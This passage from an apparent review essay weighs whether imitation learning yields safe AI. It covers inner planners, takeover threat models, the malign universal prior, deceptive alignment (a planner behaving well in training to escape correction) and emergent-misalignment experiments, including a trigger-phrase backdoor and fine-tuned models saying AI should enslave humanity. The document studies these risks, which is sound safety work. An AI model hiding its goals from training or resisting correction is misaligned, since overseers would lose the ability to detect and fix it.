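Krueger and Cohen had discussed the argument online before the paper. Cohen accepted that a good imitator of people would contain a planner, but expected the planner to be as weak, cautious and lazy as people are. Krueger called Cohen's point about the data very good but wasn't sure it was decisive. He pictured neural networks as learning through a series of sudden insights followed by corrections. A network might discover planning in general first, and only later learn the limits and habits of human planning. Until then, it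 would plan better than a human, which would make it a worse imitator.

Cohen and Hutter reply to a related worry, that a learner might settle on an explanation very close to the right one. They say that if a small change to the network would explain the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change. This argument applies more to the end of training than to the period that worried Krueger. During that period, however, a network that learns from recordings only produces probabilities for the training program to score. The period is dangerous mainly if engineers let the half-trained network act, as in online imitation, or if the planner can somehow prevent the later corrections.

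### Prediction and the control of attention

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, "needs goals in order to decide how to think". This is a reply to the common suggestion that an oracle would be safe because it wouldn't need any goals. An oracle has to choose which information to gather, which strategies to try and how to improve its own code. Even telling someone the time, which doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, depends on having bought a watch and learned to turn one's head towards it.

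Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitators. To predict the courier's next step, a network must focus its limited computation on the details that matter, such as the carpet rather than the colour of the walls. A part of the network that directs this computation well might amount to an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so this agent might try to take control of humanity to predict better.

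One weakness is that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal, and the advice to gain control first suits long-term goals much better. Cohen and Hutter's main reply concerns how the agent would represent the effects of its choices. In the simplest account, a choice changes what the network computes next, and its effects end when the prediction comes out. A more complicated account adds that the choice changes the state of a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both accounts fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside the machine until it finishes. An agent with the simpler account would have no reason to look for a way out of the machine.

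An imitator has to know a lot about Earth to predict people, and Earth includes the computer that the imitator runs on. Cohen and Hutter argue that the second account is still longer, because a planner has to compare actions it might take with actions it never takes, while a description of Earth includes only what actually happens. However good its description of Earth is, the planner would need extra rules for how each hypothetical choice would alter one particular computer.

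Yudkowsky points out in his essay that computation always affects the outside world. A spinning hard drive, for example, slightly moves things in the next room. Cohen and Hutter agree that such side effects are possible but argue that a planner that has never observed any is unlikely to look for them.

Much depends on whether the system's choices about attention had visible effects outside the computer during training. They have none when a clone learns from fixed recordings. Yudkowsky's oracle, by contrast, gathers information and rewrites its own code, and it can observe the results of both. A language model that searches the web before it answers falls between the two. If engineers reward it for choosing useful searches, an account limited to the computer no longer explains its results. That training would go beyond imitation, but engineers could easily add it and so remove the condition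 on which the reply depends.

### A planner inside a simulated person

In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky made a shorter argument about human imitators. He argued that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions lead to a goal) must contain the ability to do those things. Cohen and Hutter supply the conclusion that the reasoning part will find that controlling humans is the best way to reach its ends, and will take control.

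The first step is hard to dispute, because a network that reliably predicts a strong chess player's moves must contain something that finds strong moves. Cohen and Hutter object to the second step, partly because imitating people requires only human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy.

They also object that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. A means-end procedure takes a goal, a list of available actions and their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose a network that predicts what a factory owner will type contains such a procedure, which may work out which emails and payments would get computers manufactured. These emails exist only as numbers in the computer's memory, and the rest of the network uses them to predict the owner's next keystroke.

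The procedure would be dangerous if the actions it chose among were writing values into the memory locations that hold its answer, because finishing the plan would then also carry it out. But no human acts by writing values into a network's memory, so imitating humans does not train the network to solve that problem.

If engineers connect the network to a real email account, the predicted keystrokes will send real emails. That makes the reply less reassuring, although the plan is still a prediction of what the owner would do for the owner's reasons. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if some goal other than the owner's comes to determine the output.

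In a separate online discussion, Yudkowsky explained why he expects this. He thinks training on human thoughts can produce powerful systems, but that at the extreme it produces a powerful inner planner that works out how to imitate people. Christiano replied that planning and imitation can go together in two ways. A network may plan because it imitates people who plan, in which case its goals come from them, or it may imitate because an inner planner has found that imitation serves its goal, which could be anything. Most real systems would be a mixture, but Christiano thought the difference was central.

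For Christiano, the question is whether the second kind of system appears before or after imitators become superhuman. An imitator can be superhuman in a sense just by running faster than a person. He thought the language models of the time were strongly of the first kind. It was much easier to get them to plan by having them imitate people who plan than by giving them text they could predict only by solving a hard problem. He thought even odds were a reasonable starting point, and that each more capable model of the first kind was weak evidence that the second kind would appear late.

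Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gave a reason to expect the change sooner. A direct description of a human brain is very long. A system that can reason about why brains are as they are, for example by considering evolution, could predict people with a shorter description. Kosoy argued that reasoning of this quality is hard to separate from pursuing goals, so the shorter description would tend to be an agent. She expected the change to come before AI could infer facts about brains in this way, but couldn't name a concrete milestone.

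Another participant objected that a rule for searching through possible explanations may fit in a few lines and still need an enormous amount of computation, while a network can do only a limited amount for each prediction. If that limit matters more than the length of the description, training may produce a large collection of human habits rather than a compact planner. Kosoy doubted that it would, because a planner might add little to the computation needed to simulate a brain.

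Experiments can at least partly address this part of the dispute. But the most capable language models have since been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which can itself produce planners, so their behaviour is no longer a clean test of what imitation does.

### Predictions controlled by other minds

A *universal predictor* is an idealised predictor that assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced its data, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. This weighting is called the *universal prior* or the *Solomonoff prior*. In 2016, Christiano argued that it may give a lot of weight to programs whose output intelligent beings control.

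Some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose very simple rules produce very rich behaviour. Beings with preferences might evolve in such a universe, realise that people in some other world use a universal predictor to make important decisions, and try to influence those people.

Suppose the predictor's data are recordings of the human courier. The beings would make their universe output her moves one by one, so that the predictor gave more weight to the program containing the beings as an explanation of the data. Then, when it suited them, they would output a deliberate mistake. In the version that Cohen and Hutter answer, such mistakes would lead people to build an AI that takes control of humanity and serves the beings' interests.

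This program might compete with a straightforward model of Earth because that model is also long. The model has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from, and picking out one camera on one planet takes many bits. The beings can instead concentrate on data that affect important decisions.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings also have to pick out the right camera, so specifying it takes the same number of bits with or without them. Concentrating on important data does save bits, but a program can do this directly, and "output data from an important world" is a simpler instruction than "simulate beings who choose to output data from an important world". If the version with the beings were simpler, they add, we should also believe that such beings produced everything we have observed.

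Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a similar intuition: if the universal prior is right to give weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation, then we should too, and nobody is attacking the predictor. Wyeth later changed his mind "somewhat", so not everyone who finds the malign prior argument odd thinks this reply is enough.

In an online exchange with Christiano, Cohen estimated the length of each part of the two explanations. His estimates are rough guesses with wide ranges.

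| Part of the explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 |
| Their universe has not yet begun its output | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40, later 25 |
| They choose to output other worlds' important data | 15 |
| They choose to insert a deliberate mistake | 5 |
| **Total with the beings** | **96, later 81** |
| **Direct program for important data** | **30** |

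With the later figure, the beings' program is 51 bits longer, so the direct program gets about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much weight. Much of the discussion concerned the third row. Cohen argued that the beings can't observe how the program that runs their universe produces its output, so intelligence and effort would hardly help them control it.

Christiano thought the comparison came out overwhelmingly the other way. The beings don't need to know the output rule, because they can place their data in many places where a simple rule would probably read it, such as the highest-energy events of their universe. A short program that looks for deliberate signals would then find them more easily than it could find important decisions. He was also surprised that the fourth and fifth rows total 20 bits, as if only one civilisation in a million would try. A civilisation with only a 1% chance of trying would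 lose just 7 bits. His main doubt was whether any advanced civilisation would want to do this.

No experiment can settle these numbers, and it isn't clear that they apply to real imitators. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program couldn't literally use it or simulate anyone else using it. A neural network doesn't come close to considering every possible program, and it has too little computation per prediction to run the history of a civilisation. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will build.

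Two safeguards would help even if he is right. Christiano accepts that the beings can't do much damage if no single prediction has high stakes, because each deliberate mistake reduces their program's weight. The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed also protects against sudden mistakes, because it queries the demonstrator when a hostile model predicts a strange move. This protection works only while the true model stays on the shortlist. If the hostile models had a million times its weight, the shortlist's threshold would have to be below a millionth, which would allow vastly more queries.

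### Good behaviour in training for the planner's own ends

The planners described so far might imitate badly during training and so be detected. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes one that would avoid detection. It has a goal of its own, and it represents the fact that it is part of a program in training. It predicts that if it behaves badly, the training process will change its parameters (the numbers that determine what the network does) and perhaps its goal as well. So it behaves well until training ends and then pursues its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

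In the case of imitation, the argument concerns two networks that fit the recordings equally well. One simulates the courier and outputs her probable next step. The other contains a planner that outputs the same step as long as engineers are training it. Both have the same loss, so training does not directly favor the first over the second.

Hubinger and colleagues' examples are all reinforcement learners, and as Cohen and Hutter read them, *model-free* ones, which learn without a model of their environment. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that deceptive alignment could happen, and examples can fairly support that claim. But Cohen and Hutter object that an example about one algorithm is poor evidence about another. Hubinger says the argument covers machine learning in general. A reinforcement learner gets a score for what its actions lead to, sometimes many steps later, so training can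 favour parts of the learner that represent a world that persists over time, whereas an imitator gets a score for each predicted action, and none of its predictions changes the recordings.

Cohen and Hutter then ask why the planner would represent itself as part of a computer that will still exist after training. Training preserves a part of the network only if it helps to predict the next action, and a planner can do that without representing anything beyond the current prediction, such as the next change to its parameters or the network's deployment. It also doesn't need any idea of which physical object it "is", and existing planning programs work without one.

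This reply is weaker for language models than for courier robots. The text that a language model learns to predict includes accounts of how engineers train and deploy neural networks, so the model needs to represent those facts to predict the text well. It therefore already has some of the information that Cohen and Hutter consider an unnecessary extra, though a planner inside the model wouldn't necessarily apply that information to itself.

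They also doubt that the planner could protect itself from training. Some part of the network, which they call the *subimitator*, has to work out what a human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve the subimitator's answer, which requires no computation. Training should therefore replace the planner with a constant "yes", or reuse its parameters to improve the imitation, for example by finding exceptions to the subimitator's usual answer.

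The planner also could not steer the changes to its parameters. Each training step adjusts a huge number of parameters, each according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. The planner's only real choice is whether to approve the imitation, and if it doesn't, the resulting errors make training change it more. That choice gives it almost no control over how so many parameters change, and Cohen and Hutter think it very unlikely that all the adjustments would be zero.

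Small adjustments might still leave the planner intact for a long time. Suppose its approval is a number z, and a share g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) of the subimitator's answer reaches the output. The effect of a small change in z is proportional to g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when z = 0 but only about 0.00005 when z = 10. A planner that approves strongly enough therefore gets almost no correction through z. It could still erode in other ways. For example, engineers often shrink all parameters slightly at each step, which would wear down a part that contributes nothing. How much the planner erodes before training ends depends on the details of the network.

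Cohen and Hutter say their argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. The planner might share parameters with the subimitator or lie entirely within it. Even then, they expect the planner to fade. They compare this to what happens in a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist in a sound recording. If engineers stop training the network on sound, it will get worse at recognising artists as its parameters become specialised for pictures.

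Hubinger's later writing suggests that the disagreement is about what training produces, not whether imitation is a good aim. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which he co-wrote, grants that imitation has many of the same safety benefits as predicting humans, since both try to produce only the outputs of safe people. In an online discussion, he argued that if engineers know only that a model behaves like a certain person, they have probably trained an inner planner whose goal happens to produce similar behaviour. He also thinks fairly simple and safe kinds of imitator exist, but that engineers would need more than the model's outputs to be confident they had trained one.

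Cohen and Hutter put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a disaster, while Hubinger puts it on anyone who wants to run the model. Cohen and Hutter's approach is reasonable for a regulator who has to choose which kinds of AI to restrict first, because extending concerns about reinforcement learners to imitators requires a separate argument. An engineer about to give a particular model a lot of power has good reason to follow Hubinger, because the erosion argument doesn't include an estimate of how long a planner would survive.

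### Emergent misalignment

Experiments show that training a language model to copy a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour far outside that set. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant gives an answer containing security flaws that it doesn't mention. The training was ordinary supervised learning, and every example was about code.

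They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a user who was merely bored. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

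Control models trained on secure code didn't give such answers. Models trained on the same insecure code very rarely did so when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which depends on the code appearing to come from an assistant that harms its user without telling them.

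Another control group of models learned to comply with harmful requests. They agreed to such requests far more often than the insecure-code models did, but were much less likely to give hostile answers to ordinary questions. So the insecure-code models had not simply lost their training to refuse.

In a further test, the training examples contained insecure code when the user's message included a trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so testing it without the phrase would not have revealed the problem.

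A policy that puts security flaws in code but otherwise behaves normally fits the original training examples about as well as one that acts like a malicious assistant in general. Log loss on coding examples can't distinguish them, just as recordings of the courier's usual route can't show how she would behave at a fire door. The bad behaviour also spread more beyond coding when the examples were more varied. Models that repeatedly saw only 500 different examples showed much less of the effect than models that saw all 6,000, even with the same amount of training.

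A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates of harmful answers as high as 50% in some models. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models learn the broad policy. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other topics. Without the penalty, training led to the broad policy, which achieved a lower loss for the same size of change to the network.

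This result gives some support to Krueger's general worry, because training favored a broad, simple explanation over a narrower one that was closer to the examples. It doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's reply, because the fine-tuning data included nothing that would count against the broad explanation. They assume that the model is fitted to all the data, whereas fine-tuning fits it to only the newest and smallest part. Mixing in good answers on other subjects is an easy way to supply the missing evidence, though the trigger experiment shows that good examples can also teach a model to behave badly only under certain conditions.

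The experiments don't show that fine-tuning created an inner planner. The models gave hostile answers to some questions and ordinary answers to most, and nothing in the results suggests that they were pursuing one aim across conversations. A deceptively aligned planner would have had a strong reason to hide its hostility from the researchers, but these models stated theirs openly in reply to simple questions.

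The models seem instead to have imitated a malicious character. They had already learned in pretraining how malicious people and fictional villains write, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples made such answers more likely. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to morally questionable characters and was stronger after this kind of fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern reduced the bad answers, and fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

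A model that imitates a villain can still do damage, but it is easier to correct than a planner that hides its goal, because ordinary questions can reveal the bad behaviour and further training examples can change it. To find a hidden planner, researchers would have to look for a model that works towards the same outcome in unrelated tasks and behaves better when it has evidence that someone is testing it.

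## Whether imitation can match or exceed its teachers

A safe imitator reduces risk only if people use it. Suppose a courier robot trained to imitate people delivers 40 parcels a day, and a rival trained to maximise a reward delivers 60. The courier company will be tempted to buy the rival, or to train the imitator further for speed. If it does either, the argument that its robot is safe because it acts like a person no longer applies.

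### When the copy has different abilities

In *Against mimicry*, another Arbital essay, Paul Christiano considers the simplest imitator, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

Christiano thinks some common objections can be answered. If the user's body differs from the robot's, she can operate the robot by remote control, so that her demonstrations consist of commands the robot can carry out. If the task is too hard for her, an AI that already handles basic movements can help her, and the new system can learn to imitate the pair.

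He sees no easy answer when the machine's abilities differ from the person's. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of her attempts and knocks them over on the other 5%. A robot can knock them over just as she does, but it takes 10 seconds to stack them. If the robot always knocks them over, it does something she does 5% of the time, and the KL divergence with the robot's policy as the first argument is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it stacks them slowly, it does something she never does, and the divergence is infinite. Minimizing this divergence would therefore make the robot fail every time.

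Michael Cohen replied online that good sequence prediction has a well-defined objective. Like log loss, it minimises the divergence with the person's policy as the first argument, so the imitator will learn everything she can do that it is able to learn. Always failing is a terrible answer under this objective, because it gives no probability to succeeding, which she does on 95% of her attempts. Cohen saw the complaint that the robot should just get the blocks stacked as a wish for safe AI in general.

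Changing the order doesn't make the robot useful. Suppose it can stack the blocks at her speed once in 100 attempts. If it always tries to, its divergence from her behavior is about 4.2 nats, while the divergence for slow stacking is still infinite. To minimize divergence, the robot therefore keeps rushing and drops the blocks 99 times out of 100. The objective is well defined, as Cohen says, but a robot that can't meet it may do useless work.

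Christiano later explained that he was mostly thinking of systems that imitate a person with AI assistants. If each new system has to imitate a person helped by the previous one, that assisted person becomes more capable every round and eventually exceeds what the network can copy. He suggests training the system to maximise something, such as an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A robot trained this way could learn to stack slowly, which its user never does, so this training no longer provides the guarantee that made the copycat attractive.

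Christiano's worry that imitating someone can be harder than matching her results applies even to very capable machines. Eli, a forum user, records the example of the Go master Shuusaku. It is harder to build a program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from Shuusaku's than to build one that beats him, because there are many ways to win that don't resemble his play.

One of Cohen's critics feared that dangerous AI might therefore arrive before safe imitators, since such an AI could do great harm without an accurate model of human values and quirks. Cohen agreed that reward training needs much less data than imitation for tasks such as chess. But he thought an AI would have to predict people's strategic reasoning to take over the world, so it would need much of the knowledge an imitator needs.

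### Copying someone who keeps learning

*Continual learning* is the ability to keep improving with experience, as a human courier does when she gets better at her job over the years. A frozen copy of her may lack this ability. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued that a system can't acquire it by imitation.

His main example is a *deep Q network*, a program that learns Atari games such as Breakout by trial and error. It has one rule for choosing moves and another for permanently changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it plays. Suppose engineers record its moves over a million rounds, as it goes from random to skilled play, and train a *transformer*, the design used in most language models, to predict each next move. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

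Byrnes asks whether this copy would go on improving, as the original would if its training continued. He argues that it would not:

1. The original improved by changing its weights, and each change built on earlier ones.
2. The copy's weights are frozen, so it can represent new learning only in its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes from the text or moves in front of it.
3. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce in those activations what the original does by changing its weights over millions of steps.
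4. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, because the original's learning program is one of the explanations it considers. Training a transformer only finds the closest match among the things a transformer can compute.
5. In practice, the only way to find out where a large learning program ends up after millions of steps is to run it. The engineers would then be running that program, not an imitator.

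By the same argument, a language model could imitate a student before and after a month of category theory, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a new field. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a small number of weight changes. He thinks future models might match what a group of geniuses could do in a minute, but not in a century. He does not conclude from this that language models can't become superintelligent.

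There is little direct evidence on this question. Some researchers have trained transformers on recordings of other programs as they learn. Byrnes suggests a simple test, which is to stop the recordings well before the teacher finishes improving and check whether the transformer outperforms the best play in them. He knew of no paper that had shown this. One reader offered a counterexample but agreed, after rechecking, that the model's training data had probably included the teacher's later and better play.

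Another reader trained a small network with memory to imitate 50 steps of a standard rule for choosing among slot machines, and the network kept learning until step 100. This shows that imitation can teach a simple kind of learning. But the rule only tracks how often each machine was tried and how well it paid, which is far less to track than a million changing weights.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining

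*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text a model can read while it works. On this view, a model with frozen weights can learn by writing notes to itself, such as where to look first the next time a certain bug appears.

Writing notes lets a transformer do more steps of calculation in sequence. A model with 100 layers can do only about 100 sequential steps before it produces a token, but if it writes 10,000 tokens and reads them back as it goes, it can do about a million. Notes can also store a lot of information. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a million tokens can hold about as much as a million 16-bit weights.

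Byrnes objects that a model with frozen weights may not be able to understand its own notes. He imagines a language model whose training text contained nothing about linear algebra. Its users put several textbooks on linear algebra into its context and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail, because it can't understand eigenvectors until it understands matrices, and it has to work out both from the beginning for every token it writes. Taking notes wouldn't help, because they would only add to the text it has to understand in this way. A human student would need weeks, but her brain would change as she read, so sentences that had made no sense to her would start to make sense.

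One participant in the discussion accepted that current models would fail this test, but thought that RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to the way it reads. They also doubted that automating AI research requires learning new ideas this deeply, because models already know the main ideas of statistics and machine learning, and many useful discoveries need few new ones. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement rests mainly on intuitions about how much a fixed network can do with unfamiliar ideas.

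Engineers can also retrain the model at intervals. The model could keep notes for a few months, and engineers could then train the next version on the most useful ones. One way to move such notes into the weights is self-distillation, which has taught a model about natural disasters it had never read about. In February 2026, Sakana AI published another method, in which a second network turns a document directly into a small set of extra weights.

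Retraining changes the weights, so Byrnes counts it as a real learning algorithm, but the learning comes from the retraining loop rather than from imitating a person who learns. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could use such a loop to develop useful new concepts. Cole Wyeth, an AI alignment researcher, would weakly bet that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, is enough for continual learning.

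Some people at AI companies are more confident. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying the company had evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. They may know about unpublished results, but they also have a commercial interest in optimism.

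### Whether added learning keeps the safety argument

Wyeth proposed a plan for AI safety that relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that imitation is probably safe. Byrnes objected that a frozen imitator would be far less capable than the person it copied, because it couldn't keep working out new things for years, as the person could. If engineers added a separate learning system, the agent would be trained partly by imitation and partly by something else, and Cohen and Hutter's argument wouldn't cover the second part. For example, engineers might clone Pac-Man players who are kind to the ghosts, then train the clone to increase its score. Byrnes expects the clone would quickly stop being kind.

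Wyeth replied that the extra learning doesn't need a different objective. He had in mind an agent trained only to imitate, with better algorithms that keep it faithful for longer. Since people learn, a faithful imitator would also learn, in the same way.

Byrnes proposed a test to locate the disagreement, using AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. Engineers stop AlphaZero's training at a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and train a transformer on the whole history of its improvement. The transformer must then continue that improvement to 3,500, far above any human, without changing its weights. Wyeth thought current methods would certainly fail, but he expected a future imitation learner to succeed if it could use a chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed. He later suggested that such a learner might actually change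 its weights as it worked, using an update rule it had learned by imitation.

Byrnes then asked why Wyeth would need the rest of his plan. If engineers could find a learning program that matched a particular person, they could run a million fast copies of that person to work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that a copy might not stay faithful for 1,000 years of work. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a faithful copy would do.

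Wyeth's proposal preserves the aim of the safety argument, because the system's objective is still to do what a person would do, including what she would do after learning more. But engineers can check the copied learning rule only against the months or years of learning that someone recorded. After that, any error in the rule affects what the copy learns next, and engineers have no human record to correct it against.

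An imitator that learns by storing notes may be easier to correct than one that learns by changing its weights, even if it learns less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that an operator can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

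### Averaging over many demonstrators

A model that imitates many people can sometimes do better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from an online chess site. Each model was trained only on games between players rated below a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models were given the moves as text, without the board or the rules.

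If the teachers all face the same positions equally often, a perfectly faithful model's average result is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. The improvement comes from lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly among six blunders. A faithful copy finds the best move 40% of the time, but a copy at a temperature near zero always finds it, because only 10% of players choose each blunder.

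At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. A player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% against the weaker player. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, while a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble a careless player rated 2,000. The data fit this explanation, since the stronger groups' moves varied less in common positions. Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote among the players, which removes random mistakes but keeps any mistake that most of them make.

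The gain came mainly from a few positions. When Zhang and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to judge the moves of the model with the 1,000 limit, they found that lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. They stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

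Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two more ways for an imitator to beat its teachers. They trained models on sentences written by simulated experts about a fictional world. In a test of voting among experts, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. At a temperature of zero, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the errors were scattered and the correct answer was usually the most common one.

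A model can also learn which expert to follow on each subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text about their own field. On an equal mixture of questions, each expert scores 50%, while a faithful imitator of the combined text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. This improvement doesn't require lowering the temperature. In the experiments, models could come close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

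The third way is to combine facts when no single expert knows them all. This was harder. On questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, a model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Its score rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues leave out the ability to discover entirely new skills, which Byrnes thinks imitation can't provide.

Voting, or always taking the most common action, can make an imitator safer in some ways. If 1% of couriers steal parcels, a faithful copy will sometimes steal, but a voting imitator won't. However, if 60% of couriers block the fire exit, the voting imitator will block it every time. Voting also makes the imitator less faithful over long tasks. If the most popular move in a game has a probability of 0.4 at each of 40 turns, a faithful copy has about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of playing it every time. A person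 would almost never play the whole game that way, even though each move is ordinary, so we can't judge the voting imitator's safety by how often people do the same.

Combining expertise weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument in a different way. No human has had the knowledge of every profession, so human history offers less evidence about what someone with that knowledge would do.

### Predicting people nobody has observed

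*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes getting better work from a predictor by changing what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues regard a language model as a model of the world that predicts what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the whole process that collects text from the internet. The prompt serves as text the camera has already recorded. The model infers what kind of world would produce that text and predicts what the camera would record next.

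For example, a user could give the model a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for a record from a year later. To answer well, the model would have to predict the year's work in between. The user would get the results of research that nobody has done, although each step would be a prediction of what a human would do. Hubinger and colleagues hope to reach "slightly superhuman" performance on individual tasks this way, and they consider it the safest known way to get such performance from models like these.

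The user can control only the text in the prompt, not the facts behind it. If a prompt contains a news report that a man has left San Francisco, the model might infer that he went home to his family or that there was an earthquake, depending on what other information it has about him. Likewise, a heading that names a famous human scientist doesn't guarantee that the model will predict what that scientist would write, because anyone could have typed the heading.

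The main danger is that the model may predict the output of another AI, possibly a hostile one, without the user realising it. Asking for better work makes such a prediction more likely. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a person wrote a certain kind of paper, but an AI is 1,000 times as likely as a person to produce one as good as the prompt describes. The odds then become about 10 to 1 that an AI wrote it. If that AI is hostile, a model that predicts it accurately may reproduce its bad advice as well as its skill.

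This method therefore keeps the safety of imitation only while the model predicts a human author, and the user needs to know how the model interprets the prompt. Requesting a good week's work from a known kind of person is fairly easy to defend, but requesting a scientific breakthrough from 2050 is not, since by then the most likely author may well be an AI. It is also unclear whether a model trained only on past text can predict the future well.

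### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A robot can use an inferred reward to outperform its teacher if the reward captures what she was trying to do rather than how well she did it. The robot can't tell the two apart from ordinary demonstrations. If the human courier's trips take 14, 12 and 10 steps, a learner that treats them all as examples of good work will aim for something like the average. If someone ranks the trips from worst to best, the learner can infer that fewer steps are better and look for a route with 8.

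A common way to learn from rankings is to choose rewards that make the observed comparisons probable. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two trips, the probability that a judge prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

With a penalty of 1 point per step, this gives a probability of 0.88 that the judge prefers the 12-step trip to the 14-step one.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked but imperfect demonstrations and then uses RL to train an agent on it. The agents outperformed their demonstrators and the best cloning and IRL methods of the time. Brown and colleagues believed that T-REX was the first IRL method to outperform its demonstrator significantly without extra knowledge, such as which features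 are good or bad, while also working on Atari games.

T-REX tolerated a modest number of mistakes in the rankings. It could also work without a human judge, by ranking a learner's later attempts above its earlier ones, even when the learner improved unevenly. This saves a lot of work, but the learner has to be getting better at the task the engineers care about. If a courier is gradually learning to look busy, ranking its later attempts higher will produce a reward for looking busy.

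The robot surpasses its teacher by using information from the rankings, not by copying her. But the rankings include no trips better than the best demonstration, so the more the robot improves on that demonstration, the more its safety depends on the reward being right for trips on which no one has checked it.

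## Whether imitation's safety survives later reinforcement learning

Developers of language-model agents first train them to imitate, through pretraining and fine-tuning, and then train them to earn rewards. In this later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, an automated *grader* scores the results, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) observes that the leading AI companies are still scaling this stage up massively.

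The argument that a faithful copy of a person would be safe applies to the model only before reinforcement learning. Some of that safety might remain if reinforcement learning changed the model very little, and developers often add a penalty to the reward to keep the change small.

### The penalty for departing from the imitator

For a prompt x and an answer y, training with the penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

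E[R(y | x)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

The first term is the average reward R of the answers that π writes. The *base policy* π₀ is the model before RL, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. The objective subtracts β points of reward for each nat of divergence. Because the learner's policy π comes first in the KL divergence, the divergence is infinite if π ever gives an answer that π₀ would never give.

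*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(y | x)/β)
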